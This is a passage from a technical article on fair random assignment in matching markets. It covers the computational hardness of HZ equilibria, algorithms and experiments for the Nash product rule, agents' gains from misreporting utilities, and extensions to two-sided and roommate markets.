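Tröbst and Vazirani proved that finding an envy-free, Pareto-optimal allocation is also PPAD-complete, even though it doesn't require prices and the allocation need not be an HZ equilibrium. They showed how to turn any market into a larger one such that an envy-free, Pareto-optimal allocation of the larger market yields an approximate HZ equilibrium of the original. A fast method for finding such allocations would therefore also solve the problem of finding approximate HZ equilibria, which is already known to be hard.

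The proof has five steps.

1. **Enlarge the market.** The new market has k copies of every agent and every good. It also has k/n premium goods, which the copied agents value at 2, whereas they value the original goods at no more than 1. Between every two types of agent, a chain of extra agents changes one set of utilities into the other by adjusting the value of one good at a time, in steps of ε. If one type values two goods at 1 and 0, another values them at 0.5 and 0.3, and ε is 0.1, the chain lowers the first value in five steps and then raises the second in three. Dummy agents, who are indifferent between all goods, make the numbers of agents and goods equal.

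2. **Find prices and budgets.** In polynomial time, a linear program can find prices and budgets that make the new market's Pareto-optimal allocation an equilibrium.

3. **Compare neighbours.** If two agents with the same utilities had different budgets, the one with less money would envy the other, unless she already had everything she wanted. The premium goods are too scarce for any copied or chain agent to be fully satisfied, so agents with identical utilities must have identical budgets. Similar reasoning shows that neighbours in a chain have budgets that differ by at most 5n²ε, on a scale where the largest budget is 1.

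4. **Compare the ends of each chain.** A chain can have n/ε agents, so adding up these small differences would allow the budgets at its ends to differ by as much as 5n³, which is no use. But most neighbours have exactly equal budgets, because a budget can change only when the set of goods that could be in an agent's best bundle changes.

5. **Return to the original market.** Averaging over the copies and ignoring the extra agents and goods gives an allocation of the original market. Since the budgets are nearly equal, it is an approximate HZ equilibrium, with an error of order 1/n.

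The fourth step uses a geometric argument. For one agent, plot each good as a point, with its price on the horizontal axis and its value to her on the vertical axis. Her best bundle for any budget uses only points on the upper boundary of the convex hull. Changing the value of one good moves its point vertically. The arrangement of the boundary changes only when this point meets one of the at most n lines that bound the hull of the other points, so it can change at most 2n times. With n types of good to adjust, a chain has at most 2n² changes, however small ε is. The budgets at its ends therefore differ by at most 2n² × 5n²ε = 10n⁴ε. Tröbst and Vazirani set ε to 1/(5n⁵), which makes this bound 2/n.

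The larger market has up to 10n⁹ agents. This is polynomial in n, as the proof requires, but an original market of ten agents could become one with ten billion. Tröbst and Vazirani add that the problem stays hard if the organiser tolerates slight envy and inefficiency, provided the amounts allowed shrink as an inverse power of n.

### Finding the product rule's allocation with matchings

The product rule is easier to compute than HZ because its prices and offsets are the multipliers of a convex program. Panageas and colleagues suggest informally that HZ is hard because no comparable mathematical object produces its prices.

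Hosseini and Vazirani solve the program with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which dates from 1956. It replaces the curved objective with a straight-line approximation, finds the best allocation for that approximation, and moves part of the way towards it. In a matching market, where agent i's current utility is w_i, each round works as follows:

1. Give each pair of agent i and good j the weight u_ij/w_i.
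2. Find the matching with the largest total weight.
3. Mix this matching into the current allocation in the proportion that makes the product of utilities largest.

If a matching gives agent i a utility of v_i, its total weight is Σ v_i/w_i, where w_i is the agent's utility in the current allocation. Proportional fairness limits this sum to n. Every allocation is an average of matchings, so if the heaviest matching has a weight of n, the current allocation has the largest product of utilities and the algorithm can stop.

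Consider this market:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Hosseini and Vazirani start from the single matching with the largest product. Here it gives a to agent 1, b to agent 2 and c to agent 3, for utilities of 1, 2 and 1 and a product of 2. Dividing each row by the agent's utility gives the weights:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
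| Agent 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The heaviest matching gives b to agent 1, c to agent 2 and a to agent 3. Its weight, 2 + 1.5 + 0 = 3.5, is more than 3, so the starting allocation is not proportionally fair. If the new matching has probability τ, the agents' utilities become 1 + τ, 2 + τ and 1 − τ. Their product is largest at τ = (√7 − 2)/3 ≈ 0.215, where it is about 2.11.

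The utilities are now about 1.215, 2.215 and 0.785. With the recalculated weights, both matchings weigh exactly 3 and no other weighs more, so the algorithm stops after one round. Larger markets can need many rounds. The best τ is irrational, so the product rule can require irrational shares, just as HZ can. Irrational shares alone therefore don't explain why one rule is easy to compute and the other is hard.

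The algorithm also produces the lottery, because it builds the allocation out of matchings, adding at most one each round. In this market, the organiser uses the first matching with a probability of about 78.5% and the second with about 21.5%.

A common version of Frank–Wolfe saves time by using fixed step sizes, but its first step, τ = 1, would leave agent 3 with a utility of zero, whose logarithm is undefined. Hosseini and Vazirani avoid this by using the minimum utilities that the product rule guarantees. For agent 3, the bound S_m/(n + m) with m = 1 gives 1/4. Below each agent's minimum, they replace the logarithm with a straight line, which does not change the solution. The number of rounds needed for an error of ε then grows at most in proportion to 1/ε, and each round takes on the order of n³ steps to find the heaviest matching.

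Stopping the computation early can leave a slightly inefficient allocation. The organiser can fix this with a linear program that maximises total utility without lowering anyone's utility. The result is Pareto-optimal, and its product of utilities is at least as large as before.

### Adjusting prices and offsets instead

Panageas and colleagues also give an algorithm that works through prices, using a general technique called multiplicative weights. All the prices and offsets start out equal, and each round has three steps:

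1. Rescale the prices and offsets so that they sum to n.
2. Let each agent spend one unit of money on the goods that give her the most utility per unit of money at her personal prices p_j + q_i, with no limit on quantity.
3. Raise the price of each good in proportion to the total demand for it, and each agent's offset in proportion to how much she bought, so that the largest increase is by a factor of 1 + ε.

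In the two-agent market, all the prices and offsets are 1/2 after rescaling. Either good then costs each agent 1, and both agents buy one unit of good 1. The price of good 1 rises by a factor of 1 + ε and both offsets rise by a factor of 1 + ε/2, while the price of good 2 stays the same. After many rounds, good 1 is expensive enough relative to good 2 that agent 1 switches to good 2.

The algorithm returns a weighted average of the purchases from all rounds, so no single round needs to clear the market. In this average, the total for each good and each agent exceeds one unit by at most a small error. Panageas and colleagues prove that the algorithm takes on the order of n log n/ε² rounds of n² steps each, or n³ log n/ε² steps in total.

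This guarantee is polynomial but not very practical. For 1,000 agents and ε = 0.01, the formula in the proof gives about 150 million rounds. Each additional decimal place of accuracy multiplies that number by 100, while it multiplies the Frank–Wolfe bound by 10. General-purpose methods for convex programs can have running times that grow only with the number of decimal places, but each step takes a lot of computation in large markets.

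### Experiments with up to 20,000 agents

Hosseini and Vazirani tested Frank–Wolfe on random markets, using a desktop computer with eight 2.5 GHz processor cores and 32 GB of memory. They also tested a cutting-plane method, which approximates the objective with a growing collection of linear constraints and passes the result to a linear-programming solver. An agent valued each good at more than zero with a probability of 1/20, 1/3 or 2/3. In one set of markets every positive value was 1, and in the other it was a random whole number from 1 to 20. The table shows average times in seconds over 30 markets of each kind and size:

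| Agents | Frank–Wolfe, values 0/1 | Frank–Wolfe, values up to 20 | Cutting planes, values 0/1 | Cutting planes, values up to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Under 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 2,000 | 0.84 | 1.1 | 47 | 16 |
| 5,000 | 5.0 | 6.8 | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| 10,000 | 20 | 27 | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| 20,000 | 87 | 116 | Out of memory | Out of memory |

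The target for both methods was a gap of at most 0.01% between the objective reached and an upper bound on its maximum. A variant of Frank–Wolfe also handled up to 1,000 agents in under 30 minutes when each agent needed one good of each of two kinds, such as a room and a parking space. These problems are much larger because they have a variable for every combination of an agent and two goods.

These times are impressive, but the markets with 500 or more agents were easy. Their starting matchings were already within 0.01% of the maximum on average, so Frank–Wolfe had almost nothing left to improve.

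With 20,000 agents, values up to 20 and the lowest density, each agent values about 1,000 goods above zero and about 50 of those at 20, the maximum. With this many top-valued goods per agent, a random market almost certainly has a matching that gives every agent one of hers. That matching has the largest possible product and, with all prices at zero, is also an HZ equilibrium. Any standard matching algorithm could find it.

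Markets where many people compete for a few good rooms would be a better test, but the smaller experiments offer some evidence. With ten agents and values up to 20, the starting matching had an average gap of 3.7%, and Frank–Wolfe still finished in under 0.01 seconds.

Hosseini and Vazirani write that HZ is practical only for markets of up to about ten agents. They did not measure this limit, which refers to algebraic cell decomposition, an exhaustive search that they describe as the only known method of its kind for HZ. According to Tröbst and Vazirani, the search must examine at least n^(5n²) cells for n agents. That is more than 10²¹ cells for three agents and 10⁵⁰⁰ for ten, so even a limit of ten looks too high for this method. But the limit is little evidence of how well a less exhaustive search for prices would do, and the experiments did not include one.

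### Hard markets and typical markets

PPAD-completeness is a worst-case result. If PPAD has no polynomial-time algorithms, every method for finding HZ prices must be slow on some markets as n grows, but those markets may not resemble any real one. The hardness proofs rely on utilities tuned to make prices behave like variables in a game, or on long chains of agents, each only slightly different from the next. Students' ratings of dormitory rooms are unlikely to form such patterns. The theorems also give no estimate of how long it would take to find prices in a market with 50 agents.

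An organiser could therefore try a method for finding HZ prices that might fail. Checking its answer is easy, since a small linear program can find each agent's best bundle at given prices. If the method failed, she could use the product rule instead, although participants might object if they didn't know in advance which rule would apply.

For a dormitory that assigns its rooms once a year, a guarantee that the calculation will finish, whatever utilities people report, matters more than whether it takes two minutes or two hours. The product rule has this guarantee in every market, and HZ has it when agents have only two utility values or when there are few types of good.

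## What agents gain by misreporting their utilities

Both rules base the allocation on utilities that only the agents know. In the two-agent market, agent 1 gets a utility of 1 under the product rule if she reports her true utilities of 2 and 1, but 1.5 if she reports 1 and 0. A rule is strategyproof if no agent can raise her expected utility by misreporting, whatever the others report.

Zhou (1990), in *On a conjecture by Gale about one-sided matching problems*, proved that for three or more agents, no rule has all of these properties:

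- its allocations are always Pareto-optimal before the draw;
- agents who report the same utilities get the same expected utility;
- it is strategyproof.

The theorem covers every rule that takes numerical utilities as input. It settled a 1987 conjecture by David Gale, according to *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving* (2016). An envy-free rule always has the second property, so no rule can be all three of envy-free, Pareto-optimal and strategyproof.

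A rule can have any two of the three properties. Equal division treats agents alike and gives them no reason to lie, but it is not Pareto-optimal. Letting agents choose in a fixed order is strategyproof and, if nobody is indifferent between goods, Pareto-optimal, but it favours whoever chooses first. The product and HZ rules treat agents alike and are Pareto-optimal, so under each of them an agent must be able to gain by lying in some markets. With only two agents, HZ is strategyproof, because it gives each agent their favourite good if their favourites differ and gives them equal shares otherwise.

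### Why lying cannot double an agent's utility

Tröbst and Vazirani proved that under the product rule with a disagreement point of zero, no agent can more than double her utility by lying. Suppose agent 1 lies while the others' reports stay the same. Let w_i be agent i's true utility from the honest allocation and v_i her true utility from the allocation after the lie. The lie then multiplies agent 1's utility by α = v_1/w_1.

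The honest allocation is proportionally fair for the true utilities, so

α + Σ v_i/w_i ≤ n,

where the sum covers everyone except agent 1. The allocation after the lie is proportionally fair for the reported utilities. A move back to the honest allocation would change the others' utilities by the ratios w_i/v_i. Agent 1's ratio depends on her false report, but it cannot be negative, so

Σ w_i/v_i ≤ n.

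Adding the two inequalities gives α + Σ (v_i/w_i + w_i/v_i) ≤ 2n. For any positive numbers a and b, a/b + b/a ≥ 2, because (a − b)² ≥ 0. The sum over the other n − 1 agents is therefore at least 2(n − 1), so α ≤ 2.

The same two inequalities give a slightly lower limit on α. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of Σ v_i/w_i and Σ w_i/v_i is at least (n − 1)². The second sum is at most n, so the first is at least (n − 1)²/n. Therefore α is at most n − (n − 1)²/n = 2 − 1/n.

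If s agents lie together, the same argument shows that the factors by which they multiply their utilities average at most 2 − s/n. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026) proved in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* that no group can lie so that every member more than doubles her utility. In their model, voters divide a budget among candidates, which covers lotteries over matchings if each matching is treated as a candidate. In their simulations, where voters only approved or disapproved of candidates, the product rule almost always let some voter gain by lying, but the gains were small.

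As with envy, the factor of two means little unless zero utility stands for a real outcome.

### Hiding a willingness to accept the worse good

Tröbst and Vazirani also describe markets that reach the limit of 2 − 1/n. Suppose there are four agents, three desirable goods and one undesirable good. Agent 1 values a desirable good at 2 and the undesirable one at 1, while the others value them at 1 and 0. Agent 1 can either report honestly or copy the others' reports:

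| | Honest report | Copied report |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's chance of a desirable good | 0 | 3/4 |
| Agent 1's true utility | 1 | 1.75 |
| Each other agent's utility | 1 | 0.75 |

This market is a four-agent version of the earlier one, which had 99 large rooms and one small one, so agent 1 gets the undesirable good if she reports honestly. If she copies the others, all four reports are identical and everyone gets the same chances.

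Agent 1 does worse by reporting honestly for the same reason that she envies the others under the product rule. When she reports that the undesirable good is worth something to her, she gets a price offset of 1, which leaves her with no money at the common prices. If she copies the others' reports instead, she has no offset and keeps her full budget.

This kind of lie also never leaves the agent worse off. Suppose she subtracts the same amount c from all her reported utilities without making any of them negative. Let w and v be her true utilities from the allocations chosen when she reports truthfully and when she lies, and let P and Q be the corresponding products of the others' utilities. Each allocation maximises the reported product, so wP ≥ vQ and (v − c)Q ≥ (w − c)P. Together these imply 1 − c/v ≥ 1 − c/w, so v is at least w. A student can therefore safely report her worst room as worthless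 and lower her other reports by the same amount, without knowing anything about the other students.

The organiser could make this subtraction for everyone, but agents could still gain from other lies. In the earlier market where three agents value the goods at (2, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), every agent already values her worst good at zero. If agent 1 is honest, she gets good 2, which is worth 1 to her. If she reports (1, 0, 0), she gets half of good 1 and half of good 2, which are together worth 1.5 to her.

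Using the equal share as the disagreement point makes the rule manipulable even when all utilities are 1 or 0. In the five-agent example that Aziz and Brown use to show envy, agent 2 reports that she likes a and b, and she gets a with probability 11/20. If she likes only a, an honest report would give her a with probability 1/2, so she gains by pretending to like b as well.

### Lying under the HZ rule

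Under HZ, an agent's report does not affect her budget, but it can affect prices. In Hylland and Zeckhauser's market with three jobs, two people value jobs A, B and C at 100, 10 and 0, and the third values them at 100, 80 and 0. At prices of 2, 1 and 0, the third person gets job B with probability 1.

Suppose she reports a value of 40 for job B. At the old prices, the organiser would now buy half of A for her, giving a reported utility of 50, and nobody would buy B. With C free, the only prices that clear the market are 30/11 ≈ 2.73 for A and 3/11 ≈ 0.27 for B. She then gets a 30% chance of A and a 70% chance of B, which raises her true utility from 80 to about 85.9. The other two agents' utilities fall from 50 to about 36.7 each.

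The new prices would also have cleared the market with honest reports, so the lie works by eliminating the equilibrium that she likes less. To lie this way, she has to know roughly what the others will report and which equilibrium the organiser would choose. Under the product rule, an agent can lower all her utilities by the same amount without knowing either.

### What counts as a large market

Hylland and Zeckhauser conjectured that the gains from lying under their rule disappear in large markets. He, Miralles and colleagues (2018) proved a version of this in *A Pseudo-Market Approach to Allocation with Priorities*. They start with a fixed market and make k copies of every agent and every good, so the number of different kinds of good stays the same. With utilities scaled between 0 and 1, for any ε above zero, once k is large enough, no agent can gain more than ε by lying if everyone else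 is honest. A dormitory with three types of room and hundreds of each could be large in this sense, but one with a thousand different rooms might not be.

One report among many has little effect on prices, and at fixed prices an honest agent already gets her best affordable bundle. The theorem requires the organiser to select suitable equilibrium prices and the original market to be "regular", meaning that a small change in the distribution of utilities moves each equilibrium's prices only slightly and does not create or remove equilibria.

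The market with three jobs shows why this condition matters. Suppose there are 100 copies of each person and each job, and the organiser would use prices of 2, 1 and 0. Exactly 100 people would buy B. If one of them reports a value of 40 for it, a place in B goes unsold. Lowering B's price at first leaves more of B unsold, because the other 99 spend what they save on chances of A and buy less of B. The market clears only when B is cheap enough for the people who value it at 10, which happens at the same prices as before, 30/11 and 3/11. One person's lie therefore has the same effect in a market of any size. The theorem does not apply, because the equilibrium at 2, 1 and 0 disappears after a tiny change in the distribution of utilities.

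Agents can still gain by misreporting under the product rule when the market is copied many times. In k copies of the two-agent market, suppose one agent who values the goods at 2 and 1 reports 1 and 0. She then shares the k units of the better good with the k agents who want only that good. Her true utility rises from 1 to 2 − 1/(k + 1), which is 1.5 with one copy and about 1.99 with 100. Her report changes her own budget, and that effect does not shrink as the market grows.

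*Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) points out that large-market guarantees limit each agent's gain separately and assume that agents will settle for a nearly optimal report. If many agents lie for small gains, the guarantee no longer describes the outcome. The paper proposes a stricter standard, which requires that, with high probability, no agent has any reason to lie.

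### Utilities with only two values

Aziz and Brown show that when each agent has only two utility values, HZ is group-strategyproof, meaning no group can misreport so that at least one member gains and none loses. The result follows from the procedure that repeatedly finds the group of agents with the fewest liked goods per member. By working through these groups in order, one can show that none of their members would join a misreporting group.

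In a market where agents 1 to 5 like {a}, {a, b}, {b}, {b} and {b} respectively, agent 3 gets 1/3 of b if she reports honestly. If she pretends to like a as well, all five agents compete for the two goods, and each gets a total of 2/5 of a unit from the goods they claim to like. Agents 4 and 5 take 4/5 of b between them, so agent 3 gets at most 1/5 of b, and the rest of her share is a, which she doesn't want.

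The four-agent market that allows the largest gain from misreporting under the product rule also has only two utility values per agent. Under HZ, agent 1 gets a utility of 1.75 by reporting truthfully.

The unit-demand constraint is essential to this result. Aziz and Brown give a market with two-valued utilities, five agents and five goods in which one agent can gain by lying under equal-budget pricing without the constraint. Agent 1 values one good at 10 and the rest at 1, and she gets all of her favourite if she reports truthfully. If she instead reports a value of 8 for the rest, she also gets 3/8 of a unit of other goods, which raises her true utility from 10 to 10.375. With the constraint, she could not gain more because she would already have a full unit of her favourite.

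*The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation* (Bei, Tao and colleagues, 2023) notes that, for general utilities, an agent in a market without the unit-demand constraint can also gain up to a factor of 2 by misreporting. The constraint therefore explains why the product rule causes envy, but not why agents can gain by lying.

### A truthful rule and what it costs

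By Zhou's theorem, a strategyproof rule that treats agents alike must give up some efficiency. Abebe and colleagues build such a rule from the partial allocation mechanism, which Richard Cole, Vasilis Gkatzelis and Gagan Goel introduced in 2013. The mechanism calculates the product rule's allocation but gives each agent only a fraction of her shares:

f_i = (product of the others' utilities with agent i present) / (product of their utilities without her).

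Agent i's final utility is f_i times her utility under the product rule. This equals the product of everyone's utilities divided by a number she cannot influence, so she does best when the organiser maximises the true product. If agent 1 reports honestly in the two-agent market, she does not reduce agent 2's utility, so she keeps all of good 2 and has a utility of 1. If she reports utilities of 1 and 0 instead, her allocation is worth 1.5 to her, but this halves agent 2's utility, so she keeps only half of her allocation, worth 0.75.

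The fraction f_i is always at least 1/e, or about 37%. Bei and colleagues describe a range of compromises for goods without the unit-demand constraint. One rule limits the gain from lying to a factor of about 1.41 and gives each agent at least 61% of the utility she would get under the product rule. They also prove that no deterministic, strategyproof rule for such goods can guarantee every agent more than half of that utility.

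In a matching market, an agent who keeps only part of her shares would sometimes get no good at all. Abebe and colleagues solve this by serving the agents in batches:

1. Select half of the agents at random.
2. Run the partial allocation mechanism for them, with the equal share as the disagreement point.
3. Give each of them half of the resulting shares and bring her total up to one unit with an equal mix of the available goods.
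4. Repeat with the remaining agents and goods. When fewer than four agents remain, divide what is left equally.

Serving only half of the agents at a time leaves enough of every good for the third step. An agent's report has no effect until the organiser selects her, and after that the partial allocation mechanism makes reporting her true utilities her best choice.

Each agent gets at least 1/(4eρ) of the utility she would have in the Nash bargaining solution with the equal share as the disagreement point. Here ρ is the largest factor by which removing some agents can lower the utility of one who remains. The factor of 4e ≈ 10.9 arises because she has at least a 1/2 chance of being in the first batch, where she receives half of an allocation that preserves at least 1/e of her utility.

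An agent can lose when a competitor leaves. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 value three goods at (1, 2, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (0, 0, 1). The product rule gives each agent the good with her own number, so agent 2 has a utility of 2. If agent 3 leaves, the rule gives half of good 2 to agent 1 because agent 2 can now receive good 3 instead. Agent 2 gets half of good 2 and half of good 3, and her utility falls to 1.5.

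Abebe and colleagues prove that ρ grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, though in specially constructed markets it grows without limit. In their experiments, ρ never exceeded 1. By contrast, for any rule that uses only rankings, there are markets where some agent gets at most about 1/(n − 1) of her utility in the Nash bargaining solution.

With ten agents or fewer, the equal share gives a better guarantee than the batch rule. It is also strategyproof, and every agent gets at least 1/n of her utility in the Nash bargaining solution. The batch rule is wasteful too, because at least half of each agent's probability comes from the mix of goods in the third step, regardless of her preferences. Even if every student wanted a different room, many would not get their favourite. Abebe and colleagues left open whether a strategyproof rule could guarantee every agent a fixed fraction of her Nash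 bargaining utility in markets of any size.

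## Markets in which both sides have preferences

In dormitory assignment only the students have preferences, but firms care whom they hire and schools may care whom they admit. Suppose a lottery must match n workers with n firms, one worker to each firm. Worker i has utility u_ij for firm j, and firm j has utility w_ji for worker i. The share x_ij is the probability that worker i gets a job at firm j, and it now counts towards the utilities of both.

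The product rule multiplies all 2n expected utilities. Equivalently, it maximises

Σ_i log(Σ_j u_ij x_ij) + Σ_j log(Σ_i w_ji x_ij)

over the same tables of shares as before. The program is still convex, and Hosseini and Vazirani solved two-sided markets with several thousand participants in minutes.

Panageas and colleagues give the two sides equal weight because Nash's symmetry axiom treats all bargainers alike. This is reasonable if firms and workers both have something to gain, but harder to defend for a school that ranks applicants by test scores, since the ranking may reflect who deserves a place more than how much the school would benefit.

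Pareto optimality now takes both sides' utilities into account, while envy-freeness compares participants only with others on their own side.

### Why avoiding envy may be impossible

In a one-sided market, the HZ rule always provides an allocation that is both envy-free and Pareto-optimal. Tröbst and Vazirani (2023), in *Two-Sided Matching Markets*, proved that some two-sided markets have no such allocation, even if all utilities are 0 or 1. Their example has three workers and three firms:

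- Worker 1 wants only firm a.
- Worker 2 wants firm b or firm c, and likes them equally.
- Firm a wants only worker 2.
- Worker 3, firm b and firm c are indifferent.

Firm a envies another firm unless its share of worker 2 is at least as large as those of firms b and c, so it needs at least 1/3 of her. Worker 2 wants any firm except a. She envies another worker unless her share of firm a is no larger than either of theirs, so it can be at most 1/3. Her share of a must therefore be exactly 1/3, and since neither of the other workers can have less of a than she does, each worker gets 1/3 of it.

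This wastes part of firm a, because worker 3 has no use for her third of it and worker 1 does. The following allocation doubles worker 1's utility from 1/3 to 2/3 and leaves everyone else's unchanged:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Worker 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Worker 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

But worker 2 now envies worker 3, who never has to work at firm a. Every envy-free allocation in this market is therefore inefficient.

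The table shows the allocation under the product rule. The paper gives the indifferent participants a utility of 0 for every partner, but a utility of 1 represents the same preferences and keeps the product above zero. If worker 2's share of firm a is s, firm a has a utility of s, worker 2 has 1 − s and worker 1 can have up to 1 − s. The product s(1 − s)² is largest at s = 1/3. Worker 2 values worker 3's shares at 1.5 times her own, but any other efficient rule would also have left some envy.

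Tröbst and Vazirani also give an example with symmetric utilities of 0, 1 and 2, where a worker and a firm always value each other equally. If symmetric utilities are limited to 0 and 1, an envy-free and Pareto-optimal allocation always exists. They credit this result to a 2004 paper by Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin.

The product rule itself causes no envy in that case. Suppose worker i is not certain of a suitable firm and so has a share of an unsuitable one. If a better-off worker k held a share of a firm that suits i, the two could swap a small part of it for an equal part of i's unsuitable firm. Worker i's percentage gain would exceed any loss to k, and neither firm would lose, so the product would rise. A better-off worker therefore holds no share of a firm that suits i. If k is no better off than i, k cannot hold a share of a firm that suits i but not k, because the same swap would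 help i and hurt nobody. Worker k's shares are therefore worth no more to i than to k.

### Justified envy

A worker whom every firm wants may have a stronger claim to a good job than one whom no firm wants. Tröbst and Vazirani therefore propose treating envy as a problem only when the other side's preferences support it. Worker i has strong justified envy of worker k if she prefers k's shares to her own and every firm values her at least as highly as it values k.

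Their broader definition does not require every firm to agree. Worker i has justified envy of worker k if

Σ_j u_ij x_ij < Σ_j u_ij x_kj,

where the sum on the right includes only firms that value i at least as highly as k. The same definitions apply to firms. If the organiser chooses a single matching and nobody is indifferent between partners, the absence of justified envy is the same as stability: no worker and firm prefer each other to their assigned partners.

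In the three-worker market, matching worker 1 with a, worker 2 with b and worker 3 with c is Pareto-optimal and causes no justified envy. Firm a envies firm b for having worker 2, but worker 2 prefers b. The product rule does not select this matching because firm a gets zero utility. Worker 2's envy under the product rule is justified, even in the strong sense, because firm a prefers her to worker 3 and the other firms are indifferent.

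Tröbst and Vazirani proved that every two-sided market has a lottery that is free of justified envy and weakly Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other lottery makes every participant better off. Their proof uses an equilibrium that Vikram Manjunath introduced in 2016. In this equilibrium, each worker–firm pair has its own price, which the worker pays to the firm. If the price is negative, the firm pays the worker. Everyone starts with the same small amount of money.

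If firm j values worker i at least as highly as worker k and holds some of k, it cannot charge i more than k. Otherwise it would replace some of k with i and keep the extra money. When every firm values i at least as highly as k, worker i can therefore afford everything k has, so i's envy of k is at most a small amount that shrinks to zero as the amount of money in the market does.

Weak Pareto optimality is a much lower standard than Pareto optimality. If one participant is indifferent between all partners, no change can make everyone better off, so every allocation is weakly Pareto optimal. In such a market, even a wasteful equal share satisfies the theorem.

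### How popularity can count against a worker

The product rule can perform very badly by the standard of justified envy. In another of Tröbst and Vazirani's markets, two workers, the popular worker and her rival, want only the good firm, which is indifferent between all workers. The other n − 1 firms want only the popular worker, and the remaining workers are indifferent.

Let s be the total share of the popular worker that goes to the n − 1 firms that want her. They are in identical positions, so each gets s/(n − 1). She keeps a share 1 − s of the good firm, and her rival takes the remaining s. Leaving out the indifferent participants, the product is

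(1 − s) × s × (s/(n − 1))^(n − 1).

This is proportional to (1 − s)s^n, which is largest at s = n/(n + 1), so the popular worker gets 1/(n + 1) of the good firm and her rival gets n/(n + 1). Every firm values the popular worker at least as highly as her rival, but she values her rival's shares n times as much as her own.

The exponent is n because n participants gain when she gives up some of the good firm, namely her rival and the n − 1 firms that want her, while only she loses. Each additional firm that wants her adds another factor of s, so she is worse off when more firms want her.

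The limit on envy in one-sided markets, a factor of two, does not carry over, because an exchange of shares between two workers also affects the firms. With eight workers and eight firms, suppose the popular worker and her rival exchange 1% of their shares. The popular worker's utility rises by 7%, while her rival and the seven firms that want the popular worker lose 0.875% each, or 7% in total. The percentage changes therefore sum to zero, despite the eightfold envy.

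Prices that differ between pairs can reverse this outcome. In Manjunath's equilibrium, each of the n − 1 firms spends its money on the popular worker, so with her own money she has n times as much to spend as her rival. The good firm charges both workers the same price because it is indifferent between them, so the popular worker gets n/(n + 1) of it and her rival gets 1/(n + 1).

This equilibrium also shows a gap in the proof of the existence theorem. The good firm values both workers equally, so the rival's envy is justified under the broader definition. The rival cannot afford the popular worker's share of the good firm because no firm pays for her time. The proof assumes she could, because it leaves out the income the popular worker earns from firms that don't want the rival. It therefore establishes the theorem only for strong justified envy. The broader theorem may still be true, and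 in this market splitting the good firm evenly between the two workers would leave no justified envy.

Tröbst and Vazirani show by example that the product rule does not limit justified envy to a constant factor. They leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can find a Pareto-optimal lottery that does.

### What share each participant keeps

The product rule's guaranteed shares are also much weaker in two-sided markets. Suppose participant i has a total utility of T_i for everyone on the other side and gets w_i under the product rule. Moving to the equal share would give her T_i/n. With 2n participants, proportional fairness requires the ratios of new to old utilities to sum to at most 2n, so no single ratio can exceed 2n. Therefore

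w_i ≥ T_i/(2n²).

In a one-sided market, every agent keeps at least about half of the utility she would get from the equal share. When both sides have preferences, the bound guarantees only a fraction 1/(2n) of that utility, and a roommates example by Panageas and colleagues shows that the loss can grow in proportion to n.

In a two-sided version with 100 workers and 100 firms, one worker wants any of 50 firms, which are indifferent between workers. The other 50 firms want only her, and the other workers are indifferent between firms. Nobody competes with her for the firms she wants. If she gets one of them with probability z, each firm that wants her gets her with probability (1 − z)/50. The Nash product is then proportional to z(1 − z)^50, which is largest at z = 1/51, so she gets a firm she wants only about 2% of the time.

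| | Utility from the equal share | Utility under the product rule |
|---|---|---|
| The worker | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Each of the 50 firms that want her | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Her chance of being matched with a firm she wants falls from 50% to 2% so that 50 firms each get about one percentage point more of her time. This change raises the product of utilities because it nearly doubles each firm's utility.

An organiser could prevent this loss by setting the disagreement point at the equal share, which the model of Panageas and colleagues allows. In this market, the equal share is then the only outcome that leaves nobody worse off than at the disagreement point, so the worker keeps her 50% chance.

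### Roommates

Students who share double rooms form a market with only one side, in which any student can be matched with any other. Panageas and colleagues extended the product rule to this case. Let x_ij be the probability that students i and j share a room. Requiring each student's probabilities to sum to at most one is no longer enough.

With three students, setting all three probabilities to 1/2 would give every student a total of one. But only one pair can share a room at a time, so the three probabilities cannot sum to more than one. The same problem can occur in any group with an odd number of students, because at least one of them must be left over or matched outside the group. The program therefore needs an additional condition for every odd-sized group B:

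the probabilities of all pairs within B must sum to at most (|B| − 1)/2.

Jack Edmonds proved that a lottery over matchings exists exactly when these odd-set constraints and the limit of one for each student hold. The number of odd-set constraints grows exponentially with the number of students, n, but the Frank–Wolfe algorithm doesn't have to list them because existing methods can find the heaviest matching of roommates in about n³ steps.

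For n students, Panageas and colleagues prove that each gets at least 1/(2n²) of her total utility for all the others. Comparing the product rule's allocation with an equal chance of every pair, as in the two-sided case, improves this to 1/n². The bound cannot rise by more than a constant factor. In their example, ℓ students want only one particular student. She wants only the students in a second group of ℓ, all of them indifferent, and gets one of them with probability 1/(ℓ + 1).

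A lottery that is both envy-free and Pareto-optimal may also fail to exist in the roommate problem. A two-sided market with symmetric utilities is a special case of this problem, so the example with values of 0, 1 and 2 applies. Such a lottery always exists if each pair suits both people or neither. Tröbst and Vazirani credit this result to a 2005 paper by Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver on kidney exchange, where two patients with incompatible donors can swap donors only if the swap works for both.

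### Choosing a single matching

A firm may not want a lottery to decide whom it hires. If each firm hires one worker, the organiser can find the single matching with the largest product of utilities by giving each pair a weight of log(u_ij × w_ji) and finding the matching with the largest total weight.

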